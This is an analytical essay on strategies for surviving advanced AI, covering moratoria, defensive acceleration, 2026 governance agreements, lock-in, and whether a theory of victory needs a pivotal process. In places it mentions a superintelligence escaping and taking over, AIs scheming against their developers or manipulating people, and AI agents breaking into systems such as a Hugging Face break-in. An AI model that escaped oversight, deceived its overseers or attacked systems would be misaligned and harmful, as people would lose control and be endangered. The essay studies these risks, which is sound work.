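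In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, and the Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto over the punishment of violators, and the two sides never agreed.

Countries negotiating over AI would probably also disagree about who has to act first. The country in the lead would want inspections before it gives up its advantage, while the country behind wouldn't want to reveal its secret sites to a rival that is still ahead. MIRI's draft avoids some of this disagreement by making every country declare its chips by the same deadline. But it keeps the kind of veto that the Baruch Plan would have removed.

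AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in several ways. Advanced AI could improve medicine and make people richer, whereas a bomb has only one use, so banning AI would mean giving up much more. A thief can copy a trained AI. Convergence Analysis suggests that the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned world opinion against using nuclear weapons, whereas AI has caused nothing comparable.

On the other hand, a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might escape and take over, so a government that expected to lose control of one would have a selfish reason not to build it. In the earlier game between two developers, mutual restraint was stable if the risk of catastrophe was above one in three. But leaders would have to believe the risk is that high to hold back for this reason. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Donald Trump in November 2026 as calling the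 technology "almost completely good".

Later nuclear agreements were more successful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has 191 parties and has probably limited the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea joined but later left and built them. The world has survived these four exceptions, but as Scher and colleagues point out, even one superintelligence built outside an AI treaty could be a catastrophe. An AI treaty would therefore have to work much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

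### Could defence stay ahead of attack?

Countries that can't agree to stop AI might still use it to protect themselves. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, introduced the term *defensive acceleration* for developing protective technologies faster than threatening ones. Convergence Analysis traces the idea to Nick Bostrom, who proposed something similar in 2002. If defence stayed ahead indefinitely, the world could reach existential security without permanently giving up any technology.

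Companies won't do defensive research on their own if other products are more profitable. Governments would have to fund it, reward companies that do it and ban some offensive technologies. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a technology will help defenders or attackers. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps whichever side runs it first.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would hold. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may get the technology first. Suppose AIs learn to break into power grids in 2027, and engineers finish securing the grids in 2030. For three years, anyone with such an AI could cause enormous damage. Developers could prevent this by withholding those AIs until 2030, but every developer capable of building one would have to do so. That requires more agreement than defensive acceleration was meant to need.

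They also think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They give biological weapons as one possible example. As in the earlier example of five domains, a single gap would make the whole defence fail. Governments could ban a weapon they couldn't defend against, but the ban would need worldwide enforcement, much like a moratorium.

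Defence looks more promising in particular areas. Engineers could put the kind of simple, unchangeable devices the commenter described into satellites and power stations, making these much harder for an AI to attack. This wouldn't help against an AI that designed a virus or persuaded people to do what it wanted.

Convergence Analysis suggests that defensive acceleration might work better alongside something like a moratorium than on its own. That seems right, since defenders would have more time to catch up if AI stopped advancing, and a moratorium could safely allow more capable AI if the world were harder to attack.

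### What governments and companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until nobody could control the results, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI deliberately, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

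In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the access of an employee. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to control the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while still restricting China's access to chips.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that nobody can legally enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

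Anthropic then chose METR to provide its evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can ask METR to redact information in a few agreed categories, such as user data and model architecture.

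A separate METR review showed how hard it may be to check a slowdown. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted much of the report, which made it harder for others to check. He said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but inspectors verifying a slowdown need to know what makes a company fast, which is the information companies have the strongest reasons to hide.

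In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules for pacing the most advanced AI. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

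Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents these principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. But a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden a lot of state law, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that he wasn't sure the bill was better than passing nothing.

In September Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could prevent a war if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid on their own, because Washington could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times'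 *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the agreement even defines an "incident".

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected their governments to exchange methods for testing advanced AI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a commander who approves every AI recommendation without thinking looks much the same from outside as one who considers each carefully.

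| Effort | Does it bind anyone? | Can outsiders check it? | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | No | There is nothing to check yet | None directly, though the tools could make a slowdown possible |
| White House accord, September | No | Partly, through auditors | May reduce accidents, but sets no limit on AI |
| Anthropic's evaluators, October | Only through Anthropic's own commitment | Partly, through METR's reports | May reveal danger, but can't stop other companies |
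| US–China channel and dialogue, from September | Commits both to talk, not to limit AI | Yes, by whether they meet and use the channel | May prevent a war, but doesn't delay AI |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | Not in writing | Hardly | Little effect on how fast AI advances |
| Amodei's principles, November | Only if Congress turns them into law | Partly, through audits and evaluators | Could delay AI, or do more if other countries adopted the speed limits |

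None of these efforts passes Yudkowsky's tests for a pivotal act, since they have left an AI company's best strategy much the same. They might still be the start of a pivotal process. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to a moratorium in stages, starting with measures that increase trust and openness. The dialogue and the evaluators would fit into that first stage.

There are few signs of a second stage. Bessent said in November that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation". Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

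Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A shared register of large chip clusters would be a much better sign than another promise to keep talking, because neither country can verify a limit on training without knowing where the other's chips are.

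## Would the lower risk last?

Even if the United States and China agree on a moratorium and every other country obeys it, the risk from AI stays low only while governments enforce the agreement. If it ends after thirty years and developers go back to starting five risky projects a year, humanity has gained thirty years, but its chance of getting through the next twenty years is still only about 13%.

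People who win a delay therefore have to find either a method of alignment that every developer will adopt or a way to enforce the ban indefinitely before the delay ends. If a change keeps the risk low permanently, people still have to maintain it, extend it to dangers nobody has thought of yet, and decide what to do with the future they have saved.

A delay can also grow into a lasting change. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses the term *lock-in escape velocity* for the way a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. Forethought gives the example of a dictator who is secure for only ten years but uses them to find ways to stay in power for twenty more. If AGI arrives in that time, the dictator may be able to rule indefinitely.

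Safety agreements could grow in the same way, but temporary agreements would add up to lasting safety only if they quickly became more reliable. Suppose the first lasts ten years and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before. Ten in a row would cover more than 10,000 years. If each of the nine handovers has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that they all succeed is 39%. If the first handover has a 10% chance of failing and this halves every time, the chance that they all succeed is 81%, and adding more agreements would hardly lower it.

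### Time pressure from inside

A limited AI that removed every outside threat might still buy very little time. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (Cederborg, 2024) describes how this could happen even if almost everything else goes well.

In his scenario, a group of people keep improving a method of enhancing their own minds. As a precaution, they use each new version on only a quarter of the group. They then build a limited AI that uploads them and permanently protects them from all other AI projects. It also keeps them sane and ensures that any AI they build will pursue exactly the goal they give it. A majority may vote to launch a *sovereign AI*, which would reshape the world according to its goal. A majority can also take away a member's vote, in case an enhancement has gone wrong.

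The group already has a popular proposal for the sovereign AI's goal and plans to study it for a very long time. But the most recently enhanced members realise that the procedure has changed their values. If the others find out, these members may lose their votes, and nobody will then protect the things that only they care about. They therefore want to launch the sovereign AI before anyone notices.

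They make up a quarter of the group, so they need to persuade just over a third of the others. They're also the most capable people there, and probably the most persuasive. Some of their arguments would be sound. They could warn that the AI running their surroundings might be manipulating everyone, or that the next enhancement might produce a powerful mind that hides its changed values.

The popular proposal may have a flaw nobody has found. Cederborg argues that people who can make an AI pursue a goal may be bad at judging the goal, just as people who can land someone on the Moon may be bad at predicting how the project will affect society. As evidence, he cites a version of *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This version gave a great deal of extra influence to people who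 value hurting others for its own sake. Although the proposal was fairly prominent, the problem went unnoticed for years.

The scenario contains many details, and each makes it less likely. Cederborg accepts this, but says one such path is enough to refute the claim that we can safely leave the study of goals until later. That's fair, but we still don't know how often a group would rush. The group could protect itself by agreeing at the start to wait a century after any vote to launch, and to let a later majority cancel the launch. Members with changed values would then gain much less by hurrying, because the others would have a century to discover the change.

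Ordinary politics could produce the same pressure without any secrets. In another of Cederborg's examples, the public controls the limited AI and can launch a sovereign AI if two-thirds of voters approve it in a referendum. If 70% of voters support a proposal today but support falls by one percentage point a year, its supporters have little more than three years to act.

Cederborg originally called the limited AI a "pivotal act AI" in his title. John Wentworth objected that an act isn't pivotal unless it buys ample time. Another reader replied that Arbital's definition doesn't require this, since Yudkowsky counts an AI that uploads researchers even though the researchers may fail. The reply is right about the definition, and Cederborg points out that people often call an AI pivotal just because it removes outside competition. But a pivotal act also has to be good, so a limited AI that stopped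 every rival could still fail to qualify if it mainly made it easier for a hurried group to build the wrong sovereign AI.

### How AI could make institutions last

Cederborg's group rushes because a sovereign AI might permanently determine the future. Few human institutions have lasted even 2,000 years. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses a common objection to trying to improve the far future: the effects of anything short of extinction will eventually disappear.

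Forethought cites an argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that an AGI tasked with enforcing a constitution could maintain and reproduce the system it sets up indefinitely. Human founders die and their successors disagree about what they meant, but an AGI needn't age and can store exact copies of itself in many places. If a later version seems to have changed, the AGI can load the original and compare the two.

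Suppose there are ten copies in ten places, and each has an independent 1% chance of being lost or damaged in a given year. If the AGI replaces the bad copies every year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. Over a billion years, the chance is about 1 in 100 billion. The system is more vulnerable to a single event that could destroy every copy, such as a war or a clever attack. If such an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the system will last about a million years on average.

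Regimes also fall because their supporters turn against them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that permanent loyalty would be much easier to ensure in AIs than in people. They add that a world government would have no competing states to overturn it, so its constitution could last an extremely long time.

If several groups settle space instead, each might be able to keep its own star system. Forethought thinks a group could plausibly defend one against a much richer attacker, because stars are far apart and defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust. The first division of space might then be permanent.

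Nobody has tested any of this. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the series' weakest points and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill thinks the relevant technologies are fairly likely to arrive within our lifetimes, but in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* he says he isn't very confident that lock-in events will occur.

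Copying a rule perfectly also doesn't settle what it means. Suppose a constitution tells an AGI to protect every person, and someone then makes a million emulations. The AGI has to decide whether they are people, and the constitution may not contain an answer. If the AGI keeps learning, it may come to understand its instructions differently. Regularly resetting it to its original state could prevent this, but it might then fail to recognise new weapons. The original version could check each updated version, but only if it can understand what that version has learned.

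### Would competition undo it?

A careful society can preserve its rules and still be outgrown by a less careful one. If two groups start with equal wealth, and the careful one spends so much on safety that it grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 3%, its share of their combined wealth falls from half to less than 1% in 500 years. Unless it can stop or resist the other group, its rules will eventually matter very little.

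Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land could feed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Nobody at the time chose this outcome or could have prevented it.

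Competition could do lasting harm without killing anyone. Assadi describes an extreme case, from Bostrom, in which digital minds gradually lose consciousness because being conscious doesn't help them compete. A busy and technologically advanced world might then contain nobody who could enjoy it. That would be an existential catastrophe, even though no single event caused it.

Assadi thinks three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many actors, or a defensive advantage so strong that groups can safely ignore their competitors. These correspond closely to an AI Leviathan, an international moratorium and defensive acceleration. A pivotal outcome will probably last only if it brings about at least one of these three conditions.

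If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least the chance that all three will be missing. That chance is the product of the chances that each will be missing, given that the previous ones are. Someone who gives each condition an even chance should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more, assuming neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first. To lower this minimum below 1%, they would have to think each condition is about 80% likely. The true probability could be higher, since a world government might exist but fail to control competition.

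A world government might also not last long enough. If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years, a government that lasted a million years would cover only a thousandth of that time.

Coordination without a government can be stable. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots in the 1970s and moved one place along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers watched each other and enforced the rules themselves. But a state that cheats by secretly building a superintelligence might take everything, whereas a fisher who cheats takes only a few extra fish.

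States also find it hard to trust each other after power shifts. If a country gets 60% of a disputed territory in a peace deal, it can use its new strength to demand the rest. AI might help by making promises binding. Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own, but it is hard to ensure that neither side has tampered with them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write warhead-inspection software that looked honest but would help a country cheat. The winning program could pass an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

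Recent history gives some reason to think competition is less powerful than this suggests. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage. He replies that technology now changes too quickly for competition to weed out such practices. If technology eventually stops advancing, competition will have much more time to work.

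### Dangers besides AI

Delaying AI could make some other dangers worse, because aligned AI might help people defend against them. Suppose pandemics carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year until people build good biological defences. If that takes 20 years with advanced AI and 100 years without it, the delay raises the total risk from pandemics from about 2% to about 10%. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by much more than eight percentage points.

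The authority that enforces an AI treaty may also be no help against these dangers. Inspectors allowed to look only at chips can't close a laboratory making a dangerous virus. An authority with power over any dangerous technology could respond to threats its founders never imagined, but it would also have far more power to misuse.

### Permanent safety, permanent mistakes

If nobody can undo a safe arrangement, nobody can correct its flaws. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that two parties could use AI to bind themselves permanently to an agreement, which they could not leave even if both regretted it. A country could also commit itself irrevocably to retaliating against any attack with weapons of mass destruction. That might deter attackers, but nobody could call off the retaliation if the alarm was false.

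A bad world government would be especially hard to correct. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that the elites of a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to show them a better way of life. The state could also stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might make it more stable.

Forethought argues that survival isn't the only thing at stake, using the example of a less extreme world government. In this hypothetical, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also control its citizens more and make their cultures less diverse, permanently reducing the value of the future by 5%.

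Forethought separates what an action gains by changing the chance of catastrophe from what it gains by changing how good the future is without one. If *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* is the value of the future in that case, and the subscripts *g* and *b* stand for forming the government and for the baseline of not forming it, the total gain is:

(*P*<sub>g</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>g</sub>(*K*<sub>g</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>)

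If the future without the government is worth 100, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government therefore makes things worse by 4, although it is the better choice under Maxipok.

The answer changes if the risk is higher. At a 20% risk, the world would be worth 80 on average without the government and 95 with it. The two options are worth the same at a 5% risk. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone unless a pivotal act prevents it should therefore accept a large permanent loss in exchange for safety.

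It also matters how long the danger would otherwise last. The example gives the risk only for this century. Suppose the risk would stay at 1% per century without the government and at zero with it. Out of 1,000 possible centuries, all equally good, humanity could expect to survive about 99 without the government and all 1,000 with it. After the 5% loss, those 1,000 centuries would be worth 950. So the objection is strongest against an arrangement that removes a small or temporary danger but does permanent damage.

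Bostrom defends Maxipok by arguing that futures may divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, partly because any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually improve until it was close to the best possible. A permanent 5% loss of value would then be unlikely. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid arguments that could change their mind. Different groups could also control different parts of space and use them well or badly, so the future's overall value could fall almost anywhere in between.

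This reply seems right, but it weakens the case for Maxipok less than it first appears to. Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb. The worst kinds of lock-in, such as permanent totalitarianism, count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok already means trying to avoid them. It's also much easier for rival governments to agree that humanity should survive than on which values should govern it afterwards.

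Forethought thinks lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and recommends delaying it or improving what people lock in. For example, governments could temporarily ban space settlement, or add clauses to major treaties requiring countries to reapprove them. They could also keep any one country or company from dominating the institutions that control AGI.

### A long reflection

Ord's *The Precipice* proposes that humanity should first make itself permanently safe and then take as long as it needs to decide what kind of future it wants. Ord calls this later stage the *long reflection*. Humanity would avoid other irreversible choices until people had thought carefully about ethics and heard the best arguments on every side. The aim is to preserve *optionality*, humanity's ability to choose among many different futures.

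This would be a good answer to the tension between safety and correction if people could keep the two separate, but Robin Hanson doubts that they can. He argues that ordinary changes in habits, technology and values add up within decades and become practically irreversible, and that preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a few existential risks. He also worries, as Assadi notes, that a world government would decay without competitors to keep it efficient.

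Supporters could reply that people don't need to stop all change. A society could change its customs completely and still choose a different future later, as long as nobody had taken permanent control. Allowing this change would make the plan much less oppressive, but competition would also keep shaping people's values while they are meant to be reflecting on them. If the most fertile or aggressive groups grow fastest, they will have the most influence over the eventual decision.

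The pressure in Cederborg's scenario could also arise during the long reflection. A group that expects to lose the argument, or to lose its majority, has a reason to end the discussion early. People might also never agree. The rules for the discussion could favour some conclusions, since someone has to decide whether emulations may vote, how many votes a person with a thousand copies gets, and whether an AI's arguments count as honest persuasion.

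A more modest version would make a few protections very hard to remove and let people revise everything else. The protections would still need an amendment procedure. A single country could end a good ban on dangerous AI if the ban lapsed unless every country renewed it, or preserve a bad one forever if any change required every country's agreement. Requiring a large majority and a delay of several decades for any change would avoid both problems, but the delay might be too long if the ban had made a growing danger worse.

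## Does a theory of victory need to name a pivotal process?

A protection that is hard to remove keeps the world safe only after someone has put it in place, so a plan for a safe future needs to describe both the goal and how to reach it. In 2024 Convergence Analysis proposed calling such a plan a *theory of victory*, a military term for a description of what would count as winning and a broad strategy for getting there. For AI, winning means reaching existential security, and the secure state itself is called the *endgame*.

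An endgame has to make existential risk negligible for a very long time and leave humanity's options open, so that people aren't stuck with a terrible or mediocre future. The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every major AI company to stop voluntarily and at once. People also have to be able to act on it, which rules out hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will halt AI progress for good. A theory of victory should also be robust, meaning that it meets the other four criteria in every plausible scenario, whether AI improves slowly or suddenly and whether alignment is easy or hard.

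Almost no single plan could be that robust, so Convergence Analysis expects a good theory of victory to be a set of conditional plans. For example, governments might aim for a moratorium if alignment looks hard and for something more permissive if it looks easy.

A theory of victory is meant to give people something to aim for. Governments might find it easier to work towards one safe state than to guard against each threat separately, just as beginners at chess often find it easier to learn one standard arrangement of their pieces than to memorise every opening trap. People who work on AI governance may also be undermining each other without knowing it, because they have different end states in mind and haven't said so.

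A commenter objected that military theories of victory come from studying past wars, and that nothing comparable exists for AI. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but the world hasn't reached existential security from them either, so their history is mostly useful for learning what doesn't work.

None of the five criteria mentions a pivotal act or process. It's less clear whether a plan could meet them without including one.

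### The case for naming one

Anyone who offers a theory of victory claims that the risk will fall from its present level to almost nothing. Suppose the plan is to make humanity secure by funding more safety research, raising public awareness and testing AI more strictly. Each step is sensible, but the plan doesn't explain why the most reckless lab in the world would stop, so it doesn't show how the risk would fall that far.

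This complaint comes up in the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post by the forum user Raemon, who wanted people to stop stretching the term. One commenter, who is otherwise unsure how to think about pivotal acts, says humanity has to get out of the acute risk period somehow, and thinks many vague plans that sound helpful wouldn't achieve this even if people carried out all of them.

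Plans that only delay AGI often lack a way to use the delay. Another commenter had pointed this out in person to people who held such plans, and they reacted as if they hadn't realised they needed one.

### The case against

One critic in the same discussion would rather people stopped using the term "pivotal act". The critic thinks it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones.

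The critic calls the search for a pivotal act a *wrong-way reduction*, the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Here the messy problem is how people can make AI less dangerous, and the tidy one is how someone could destroy every GPU, which may have no safe solution. The critic also challenges readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

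Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by intervening in many places and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. The critic accepts that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and stopping the reactor, but thinks most safety comes from other kinds of intervention, and expects the same to be true of AI. The critic therefore thinks people should look for forces that push developers towards safety, such as profit, culture or a useful piece of mathematics. For example, developers may want better alignment because aligned systems also work better for customers, though the critic doesn't claim that this is enough on its own.

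Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, makes two similar objections. He says people who talk about pivotal acts often assume that the world is doomed by default, which he doesn't take for granted. He also argues that a civilisation can become much safer without any single pivotal action, as in his "thousand cuts". He quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2022 that the search for single pivotal acts leads to "unrealistic pictures of what AI labs should do".

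Small gains can add up to security, at least in principle. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year, and each new measure permanently removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Five measures reduce it to 3.3% a year, so humanity can expect about 30 years before a catastrophe. Eighteen measures reduce it to below 0.2% a year and extend the expected time to more than 500 years, which is roughly when Convergence Analysis starts to call an arrangement secure.

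But this works only if every measure reduces the risk from every source. In the earlier example of five AI projects a year, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, one project that ignores all the measures keeps the total risk at 2% a year or more, however much the other four improve their safety.

### Is there a smooth path to safety?

A defender of the concept replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth, continuous process leads from 2022 to a wonderful future unless people deliberately bring about some major events. The defender granted that "heroism rarely works" may be a good general rule, but argued that it doesn't help people recognize exceptions. The defender also considered the lack of past pivotal acts weak evidence, because AGI is unlike anything in the past. Like Yudkowsky, the defender suspects that some plans seem hopeful mainly because they are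 vague.

The critic answered that this conflates the claim that no gradual path to safety exists with the claim that such paths exist but humanity won't follow one without deliberate effort. The second claim is much easier to believe, and it doesn't require any event that people would recognise as important at the time.

The critic is right that the path can bend without any sharp turn if a thousand people each deliberately push in the same direction. The power station is a weaker argument because it resembles a safe company more than a safe world. A station has one operator who controls all the layers of defence, and a regulator who can close it. Extra layers at one station don't make a careless station in another country any safer, and an AI catastrophe may not stay where it started.

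*Continuity Assumptions* points out that smooth progress in AI wouldn't guarantee safety either. Progress can also be smooth by one measure and sudden by another. The jump in ability of DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks much less dramatic when plotted against training effort instead of calendar time. But governments need calendar time to respond. If an AI passes through ten small stages in a month, a treaty that takes two years to negotiate will come too late for all of them.

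### A mechanism, an event or a commitment?

Much of the disagreement goes away if people say whether they are asking for a mechanism, a single event or an immediate commitment.

A theory of victory does need to explain what will keep every developer, including those nobody has heard of yet, from causing a catastrophe. This mechanism could be a ban with inspectors, an alignment method so cheap that everyone uses it, or defences that make a rogue AI harmless. Without one, there's no reason to think the risk will become negligible, and so no reason to call the result secure. The mechanism can work gradually, as long as the risk falls fast enough to keep the cumulative risk small.

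A theory of victory has to name a pivotal process if that just means a mechanism that many actors put in place. It doesn't have to name a single event or the date when the world will become safe, because many actors can share the work, as *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues.

People also don't have to commit to one mechanism now. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. An AI Leviathan has an 80% chance of working if it's easy and a 5% chance if it's hard, while a moratorium has a 30% chance either way. Committing today gives a 42.5% chance of success with the Leviathan and 30% with the moratorium. Someone who could first find out whether alignment is easy, then choose the Leviathan if it is and the moratorium if it isn't, would have a 55% chance.

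But finding out takes time, and waiting is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe in the meantime is below about 23%. If there are five projects a year and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 18% over two years and 26% over three, so in this example waiting is worthwhile for two years but not for three. A plan that keeps several mechanisms open should therefore include a date or evidence that would settle the choice.

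### Waystations

Carlsmith proposes aiming for *waystations*, intermediate goals that would make safety easier to reach. His examples include a worldwide pause, AI that can do alignment research, a big advance in understanding how AIs work internally, and a coalition of countries that take the danger seriously. The plan he attributes to MIRI's leaders has two waystations, a global pause and then emulated or otherwise enhanced researchers.

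He is uncertain how hard the problem is. He separates the *problem profile*, technical facts such as which kinds of training produce AIs that scheme against their developers, from the *competence profile*, the range of problems that civilisation could cope with. People can improve the competence profile but can't change the problem profile. Suppose there's a 40% chance that the problem is easy, a 40% chance that it's moderately hard and a 20% chance that it's very hard, and that civilisation's chances of coping in each case are 90%, 30% and 5%. The overall chance of coping is then 49%. Raising the chance of coping with a moderately hard problem from 30% to 60% brings the total to 61%, while doubling the chance of coping with a very hard one adds only one percentage point.

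Carlsmith doesn't want people to plan only for the worst case. If someone might discover an algorithm that turns any old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence, the obvious remedy is a very coercive world government, which has many dangers of its own. But he is also disturbed by how many approaches amount to a plan to die if the problem turns out to be hard. In hard cases, he would accept what he calls *costly non-failure*, in which humanity avoids losing control of AI but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence.

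Chris Leong, replying to the essay, pointed out that some waystations are also endgames, and that the same outcome may be an endgame in one strategy and a waystation in another. A moratorium is an endgame for someone who wants to keep it indefinitely, but MIRI's leaders see it as a waystation.

A theory of victory that aims for a waystation still needs a mechanism, but it can reasonably leave parts of that mechanism open. Carlsmith says that people who reach a waystation still have to find a path from there, and that with a good waystation it is clear why that path is much easier.

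People also can't stay neutral between endgames for long. Convergence Analysis suggests that anyone without a clear favourite should prefer steps that support several, such as raising public awareness of the risk or building up organisations that work on AI governance. But some steps help one endgame at the expense of another. Destroying AI chips, for example, would strengthen a moratorium but leave nothing to run emulations on. A government that did this would have partly chosen its endgame, even if it didn't intend to.

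### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask people who expect humanity to survive AI for the next few thousand years to explain how. They consider four main answers, which they call survival stories, and think each faces serious problems.

In a *technical plateau*, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard. The main objections are that AI may soon speed up its own improvement, and that millions of AIs of roughly human ability could be a threat without any superintelligence. Humanity could survive this way, but a plateau would be a matter of luck, so it can't serve as a strategy.

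In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the development of dangerous AI. The obstacles are that people disagree about the danger, AI is very profitable, and no competitor wants to stop alone. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the most plausible ways to overcome these obstacles. An accident is most likely to lead to a ban if an AI clearly caused it and no small change to the AI would have prevented it. OpenAI's agents clearly caused the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. But OpenAI could blame reduced safeguards, so the natural response was to improve them, and no ban followed.

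The *alignment* story requires only that powerful AIs have no wish to destroy humanity, a weaker condition than doing what their developers intend. Even so, companies want AI workers that will help them against other companies, and nearly any goal uses resources that people also need. Indifferent AIs wouldn't solve the problem for long either, because if the first superintelligences peacefully left for space, the labs would try to build some that stayed.

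In the *oversight* story, people always detect and disable dangerous AIs in time. But inspectors make mistakes, off-switches sometimes fail, and AI will occasionally gain abilities that existing safety methods can't handle. Suppose nine years out of ten are safe, and the tenth carries a 2% risk while safety methods catch up. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 13%.

Cappelen and colleagues ask whether each safe state would be an *equilibrium*, one that people have no strong reason to leave. They fear that developers with a perfectly controlled AI would be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on many small gains, because developers could use each gain to build a more dangerous AI. An account of a mechanism therefore has to explain how the risk would stay low after the mechanism has reduced it.

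They treat the four stories as layers of protection, with humanity dying only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 90% each it's one in 10,000, and at 10% each it's 66%. (The optimist who assumes 90% therefore thinks destruction 6,561 times less likely than the pessimist who assumes 10%, and survival about three times more likely. The paper mistakenly applies the 6,561 figure to survival.) They think the problems with each story rule out the most optimistic figures, and that the risk is probably at least 5%.

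The phrase "given that the earlier ones have failed" matters a lot because one failure can make another more likely. If countries are too competitive to agree on a ban, their companies will probably also rush too much to align AI well. If the four chances of success are 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the risk is about 17%, compared with about 6% if all four are 50%.

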